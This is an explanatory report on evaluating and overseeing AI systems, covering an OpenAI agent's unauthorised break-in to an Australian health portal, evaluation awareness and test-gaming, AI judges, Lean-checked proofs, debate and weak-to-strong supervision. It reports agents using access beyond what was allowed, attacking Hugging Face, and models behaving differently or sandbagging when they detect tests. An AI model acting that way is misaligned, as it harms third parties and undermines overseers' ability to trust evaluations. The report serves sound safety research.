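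On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports. Any employee can flag a case for investigation. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, and the public databases do not show this either.

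### The Medicare portal breach

None of the six reports mentioned a break-in that OpenAI had known about for a month. In June 2026, one of its agents gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had not released the model and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that when the agent had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way to run commands on the server and read internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

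Documents that the government later gave to parliament supply most of the dates, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
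| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The time between the break-in and the email is one day longer in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* because it was still 18 June in the US when the agent broke in.

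The longest delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. It found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had led it to review billions of past runs. The Australian government's systems had not detected the intrusion either, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. It has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and serves stored copies of web pages instead. These measures address the longest delay and apply before release, which is necessary when a model in training can reach other people's computers.

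For the next 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the breach but had not told Services Australia, so better detection would not have shortened this delay. The agency then took five more days to confirm the vulnerability and close the portal. It had left the email unread for almost 36 hours and initially rated the incident as low impact.

OpenAI's first notice also contained a mistake. In that email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords.

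A first notice is still worth sending quickly, as long as the sender keeps correcting it and the recipient treats it as provisional. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

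OpenAI's reporting scheme puts cases that affect outsiders on a slower track, with no fixed deadline for the full report, though the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication is reasonable because details of an open vulnerability could help other attackers, but that does not justify a delay in privately telling the organisation that has to fix it. Australia's government accepted a review's recommendations on mandatory reporting in November, but these had not yet created a duty or a deadline, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

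## What is a test worth when the system can tell it is being tested?

Most of the methods described so far depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Some language models can distinguish the two, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model also behaves better when it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave for users.

A system can detect a test without understanding it. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and cut their pollution during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

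### What a clean result can show

Suppose a hospital tests a triage tool on 3,000 simulated patients and the tool makes no dangerous mistakes. By the rule of three, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous mistakes is below 0.1%, but only for patients like the simulated ones. Now suppose the tool recognises 99% of the simulated patients as simulated and never makes a dangerous mistake on those. Only the other 30 trials show how it treats patients it takes to be real.

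| Share of the 3,000 trials that the tool recognises | Trials that show its ordinary behaviour | Upper limit on its failure rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

A tool that failed 5% of real patients would still have a 21% chance of passing those 30 trials without a mistake. At a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year, it would fail 2,500 of them. More trials of the same kind help little, since the tester would need 300,000 to bring the limit back down to 0.1%. If the simulated patients were convincing enough that the tool recognised only half of them, the limit would fall from 10% to 0.2% with no extra trials.

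The table assumes that the unrecognised trials are a fair sample of real patients and that the tool never mistakes a real patient for a simulated one. In practice the tester doesn't know which row applies.

A model that can tell it is being tested may also look worse than it is. It may behave badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). If it deliberately underperforms in a test of dangerous abilities, it will seem less capable than it is.

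### Four ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. Li and colleagues report that the models' AUC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUC measures how well the models ranked tests above real conversations, so 0.83 does not mean they recognised 83% of tests.

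Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best within its family. But the results depend on the questions and the real conversations used. Questions that work well with one model can do little better than chance with another, and all six models in one experiment rated the real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Because asking the question may also raise a suspicion that the model would not otherwise have had, Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answer honestly.

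Evaluators can instead read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, usually by having an AI judge look for remarks about being tested. This gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. AISI's tests of two Claude models show how far apart the two limits can be. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. Yet the rate at which they mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*), so the reasoning alone would have made the newer model look less aware.

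A third method is to look in a model's activations for signs that it recognizes a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented a task as a test or as real use. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions, then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay in that direction. In all six open models they studied, this measure separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and for most of the models a random direction did about as well.

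Such methods are hard to check, because nobody knows whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create an answer key by training a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They used three kinds of method based on the model's internals to predict the symbol before it appeared. The best version of each had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, and all three were close to chance on one dataset.

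Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet, even in what they consider an easy case. This may be partly because the answer key is flawed. The trained model added the symbol to nearly every question in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, but to very few agent tasks, even when its instructions stated that it was in a test.

The fourth method is to change a cue that might reveal the test, keep the task the same and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is what evaluators most need to know. The method doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on access to its internals, but it covers only the cues that someone thinks to change. It also can't show whether the model recognised a test or reacted to the new wording for another reason.

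### When only the user changes

Transluce used the fourth method in August 2026 to test whether models behave differently for different people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can give the model the user's email address, so a model may know who is asking. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 invented members of the public.

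Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests. The user's identity should have made no difference to the first three. When the user was a well-known person in AI rather than a member of the general public, Claude's confidence in its predictions was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 percentage points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

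These averages are small, but the differences for some individuals were larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then tried her identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell significantly in 16 of them and rose significantly in none. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have revealed this. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%.

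The study mostly measures models' self-reports and grading, so it does not show that models do important work differently for different people. Zhong and colleagues also expanded only the tasks that showed an effect in a small pilot. Several other tasks, mostly ones with more clear-cut answers, showed none.

Even so, the results are a problem for evaluators, who often fill their scenarios with invented people and companies. The invented employees of AI companies, universities and safety organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction as the famous names. An evaluator who logs in with a work address may therefore also be giving the model a cue, and could check for this by repeating some tests from an ordinary account.

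### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that can tell it is being tested is a problem for evaluators only if it then behaves differently. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested far more often as one stage of its training went on. The stage used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests (tests for misconduct such as lying or sabotage) in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This happened before any safety training, and none of the training tasks were alignment tests. OpenAI suspects that reasoning about how a task is graded generally helps a model earn rewards. But the model did not behave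 better as it mentioned tests more often, and in many of the tests its rate of misconduct stayed about the same or rose.

Other researchers have directly changed models' awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding it reduced such behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that stated awareness had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. The effect probably depends on the model and the kind of test, so an evaluator can't take a correction factor from one study and apply it to another model.

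When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misconduct rose modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The experiment doesn't show why. The model may be somewhat less safe in use than in tests, or suspicion of strange requests may be part of how it spots misuse, which would protect real users as well.

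Anthropic's later reports, known as system cards, give more figures but don't settle the question. The card for Opus 4.8 describes "only modest behavioral effects". The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, reports how often the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This is a serious gap because a reader can't tell from the 43% alone whether to adjust the other results up or down.

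Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness makes its new model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

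Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Claude's stated and prompted awareness moved in opposite directions, so this drop is not clearly good news without other evidence. OpenAI had a similar problem with o3. Between the end of the reinforcement learning stage and release, misconduct in a test of whether the model would falsify records fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for the right reasons or still had the wrong reasons and had stopped writing them down.

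Heidari and colleagues report that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

### Better tests and samples of real use

The most obvious response is to make tests more realistic, which should help, as the triage table shows. In Anthropic's Petri audits, more realistic tests made Claude models less likely to show signs of recognising a test. But evaluators have to confirm that the model has stopped recognising tests and not just stopped mentioning them. They also have to keep improving the tests, because newer models tend to be better at telling tests from real use.

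Developers can also replay real tasks by taking a past conversation with a user, deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own. The user's side of the conversation is genuine, and no real person receives the answer. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI found far less evaluation awareness in tests based on real use than in its usual pre-release tests. But the earlier replies still come from the old model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the old model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed even after they had replaced the last nine messages. Replays are harder for agents, because someone has to simulate how websites and other tools would have responded to the new model's actions. Outside evaluators also rarely have users' conversations to replay.

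Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception need access to a model's internals, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that use only inputs and outputs. With that access, they could suppress the awareness and see what changes, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, suppression made a model behave in a test as it did with real users, but the researchers had themselves trained the model to behave differently in the two settings. According to thezvi, suppression in Opus 4.6 reduced stated awareness but had less effect on unstated awareness. A developer that sees no change in behaviour may therefore have failed to suppress the awareness.

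The remaining option is to examine what the model does for real users, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses it sampled. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators can't trust test environments alone. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that he wants them to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its user study, is not convinced by this kind of random sampling because, he told Krywko, "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

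Chiodo's method is better for measuring how often a familiar failure happens in a system people already use. Steinhardt's objection is stronger for new models and for rare, severe failures. An unreleased model has no ordinary users to sample, and random samples of real use seldom contain rare failures. If none of the sampled users tried to build a weapon, the sample also can't show how the model responds to someone who does.

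But Steinhardt's argument doesn't make constructed tests trustworthy, and he accepts that the field does not know how to handle models that adapt without showing it. Evaluators could use Chiodo's samples to check the tests that Steinhardt's argument requires. If a model makes common mistakes about as often in a test as in similar real work, evaluators have some reason to trust the test on rarer mistakes. That reason is weakest for extreme scenarios, such as an invitation to sabotage a laboratory, which rarely occur in real use and may be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

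## How can people check work that is too long or too hard for them to judge?

A doctor can decide in a few minutes whether a triage tool sorted one patient correctly. But an expert may need days to review a program that would have taken a person three weeks to write, and some mathematical proofs are now too long for anyone to read. Evaluators have tried building longer tests and having other AI systems read the work. In mathematics, they can also ask for proofs in a form that a fairly simple program can check.

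### The shortage of long tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. If an agent succeeds on about half of those five, the margin of error on its success rate is about 44 percentage points. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated. To measure a time horizon, METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons on such tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, and that colleagues might struggle to write tasks long enough to measure them.

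Longer tasks are expensive mainly because people have to do them first. If METR paid three experts to attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 100 hours, the work would take 15,000 hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled labour in another study. At that rate, measuring how long people take would alone cost $2.25 million. With 1,000-hour tasks, it would cost $22.5 million. Each attempt would also take about six months of full-time work, and by then developers would probably have replaced the models METR wanted to test.

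METR therefore estimates many of the longer times instead of measuring them, and even the measured ones are uncertain. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the measured times come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. But it averages only the successful attempts, which makes the times too short if the people who gave up would have needed longer.

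*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend again looks more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could affect the trend too.

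METR published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

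Evaluators can use records of real work instead of inventing tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, because tasks that a program can mark are tidier than real ones.

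These figures are good evidence that a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean a 12-hour horizon at work. They are weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they assign harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

METR has also tried measuring an AI's "expenditure horizon", which does not require anyone to finish a long task. The horizon is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the better buy. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and found horizons from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models turned out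 to be noise. The method gives a graded result instead of a pass or a fail, but METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and the method has so far covered only one project.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that grades or reviews another system's output. Suppose a hospital wants to check 10,000 explanations that its triage tool wrote for patients. Staff write down what counts as a fault, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait. They give the judge these criteria along with each explanation and the patient's record, and the judge returns a verdict with reasons. Other evaluators ask for a score out of ten, or show the judge two answers and ask which is better.

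Doctors then grade a few hundred of the same explanations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The percentage of cases on which they agree can make the judge look better than it is. If the doctors and the judge each pass 90% of explanations, they will agree on about 82% even if the judge picks at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judge achieves. If the judge and the doctors agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. More than one doctor should grade some of the cases, because the judge can hardly agree with the doctors more often than they agree with each other.

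In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between two answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. The researchers also padded answers by adding a reworded copy of a list already in them. Two weaker models preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

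Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change. An AI judge's bias towards its own company's models is harder to remove. In Anthropic's Petri audits, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models more favourably than other judges did, so it helps to use judges from several companies.

The 2023 study also found that a judge can be misled by the wrong answers it is checking, a problem that matters more as the work gets harder. GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 mathematics comparisons, even though it could solve many of the problems when asked separately. When it solved each problem first and used its own solution as a reference, it misjudged only three. Today's judges are much stronger, but this remedy still requires a judge that can do the task itself.

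### Correcting the judge's count

The hospital can also use the doctors' grades to correct the judge's total. If a share p of the explanations is faulty, that total includes both the faulty ones the judge correctly flags and the sound ones it flags by mistake.

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

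p = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of the explanations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3%, which is about 933 faulty explanations out of 10,000. The judge catches 747 of these, misses 186 and flags 453 sound ones. The hospital can use this correction to estimate how many explanations are faulty, but not to identify the 186 that the judge missed.

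If doctors measured the judge's specificity on 200 sound explanations and its sensitivity on 100 faulty ones, the 9.3% estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so the hospital would gain more from having doctors grade more explanations than from running the judge on more of them.

The formula can give impossible or unstable results. If the judge flags only 3% of the explanations, the result is −2.7%, which is impossible. This happens because a judge with 95% specificity should wrongly flag about 5% of sound explanations. If the judge is barely better than a coin toss, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, so a tiny change in the share flagged changes the result greatly.

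A more common failure, and one that is hard to see in the numbers, occurs when the judge's error rates differ from those the doctors measured on another set of explanations. If the specificity on this month's explanations is actually 90%, the same 12% means a fault rate of 2.9%, less than a third of the first estimate. Sensitivity can also fall if a developer trains its tool to pass the judge's checks, because the training will remove the faults the judge detects and leave the ones it misses.

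The correction also assumes that somebody can recognise a fault. If the work is too hard for the experts, nobody can measure the judge's sensitivity on it. Evaluators can instead plant known faults in sound work and count how many the judge finds, but planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two judges each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 4% of faults. But if the second judge misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, both will miss 12%.

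Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that the second case is more realistic. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable.

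An evaluator can check whether two AI judges miss the same faults by giving both the same planted faults and counting how many they both miss. If that number is large, a different kind of check is likely to add more than a third model would. For software, that could be a set of ordinary tests that run the code and count wrong outputs, since a plausible explanation of the code doesn't affect the count.

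### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had far more material than they could read. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. If they had divided the items among themselves and read for eight hours each day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

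They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. In remarks reposted by The Code, one investigator said the team had no strong reason to think these AIs would try to undermine the investigation. The investigator thought the team had worked out the overall story and understood fairly well, in aggregate, how the agents had reasoned about some important questions, such as whether they knew their behaviour was unwanted. The investigator also expected such work to get harder.

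This kind of analysis can support claims about common patterns, because a pattern that runs through thousands of messages will still show up if some are misread. It supports claims that something never happened much less well, since one overlooked message could disprove them. AI readers may also accept the account of the agents they are studying, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did in the Mythos 5 case.

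Investigators can estimate how much the AI readers miss by reading a random sample of the items the AI did not flag, as developers do with unflagged conversations. If they read 300 of these items and find nothing relevant, up to 1% of the rest could still be relevant.

More time would also help. METR has since called for investigations into root causes, which would check, for example, whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

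### Proofs that a computer can check

When a mathematician writes a proof in Lean, a relatively small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it, so a human referee does not need to follow each step. The kernel checks the proof in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Voss (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* that the manuscripts drew criticism for "confident-sounding vagueness". This criticism concerns the written arguments and does not show that any of the theorems is false.

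When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has confirmed that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, someone who wants to prove a claim about every odd prime above 2 might type "even" by mistake. There are no even primes above 2, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept the proof. Other mistakes are harder to spot. With whole numbers that can't be negative, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

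Outside mathematicians faced these questions publicly in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

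The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The volunteers and specialists behind the statement had checked four things:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
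3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Using several checkers reduces the risk that a bug in one lets a false proof through. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. An author who slips in a false axiom can prove anything, so it also matters which axioms a proof uses. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's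 three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because experts had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof. New theorems often have no agreed formal statement. If an expert needed half a day to check each theorem's wording and definitions, 722 theorems would take 361 working days.

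A certified proof can also leave mathematicians without an explanation. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. A shorter proof may be easier to understand, and thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has used Claude to cut this one from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

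### Debate

For work that no program can check, researchers have proposed making AI systems criticise each other. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The judge only has to recognise a flaw when a debater points it out. If one system claims that a 5,000-line program is secure, its opponent can name the line that leaks passwords, and the judge can check just that line. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

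Debate has worked best when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from a story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

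*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics problems, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. These cases are closer to the problem of checking very hard work, because the difficulty lies in the reasoning and not in missing information.

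Results from 2025 are also mixed. Rahman and colleagues found in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate than after advice from one AI, by up to about ten percentage points. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measured the gap in strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They estimated how often the overseer would succeed in each of four games at a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player in an ordinary match would be expected to score about 91%.

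| Game | Overseer's estimated success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

Debate did far better than the others, but an overseer that fails almost half the time is a weak safeguard. The success rates fell further as the gap widened. These were simplified games, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system, but the low figure for planted backdoors is discouraging for the idea of using a small model to review a large one's code.

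In METR's November 2026 tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR was not testing debate, but judging a debate on a question without a clear answer would need the same skill, so the result is a reason for caution about using AI as the judge.

Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the honest one can't find the faulty step, even though it knows there must be one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that honesty can win under certain assumptions, including that the argument does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. It is not yet known whether real arguments meet that condition.

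### Weaker supervisors

Another approach uses the weaker party as a teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained a strong model on labels from a weak one and tested whether the strong model would copy the weak model's mistakes or outperform it. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 80% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%.

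When a model about as capable as GPT-2 taught GPT-4, the best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the two models on standard language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to the judgement a supervisor of advanced AI would need. Goel and colleagues later found that the student gains most when the two models know different things, so the growing similarity between models could weaken this method as well.

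Nearly all of these experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know, because otherwise they could not count the mistakes. A developer could use the same approach on a real system. They could test a weaker judge on work that experts can grade, then on harder work that takes experts days to grade, and measure how quickly the judge's error rate rises. For work too hard for experts to grade, the developer would have to assume that the trend continues.

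## How is the evidence combined into a decision about use?

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that drafts discharge letters to a patient's family doctor about what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. The hospital has a benchmark score, results from running the tool without using its drafts, and a red team's report. None of these is enough to decide whether to switch the tool on. A good average score can hide a rare but dangerous fault, and a red team that found nothing may not have looked in the right place.

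A system can also pass every test its developer has and then fail in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, when used by a limited group of OpenAI staff, failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. Whoever approves a system therefore has to judge what the tests may have missed and how much remaining risk to accept.

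### Setting the acceptable level of risk

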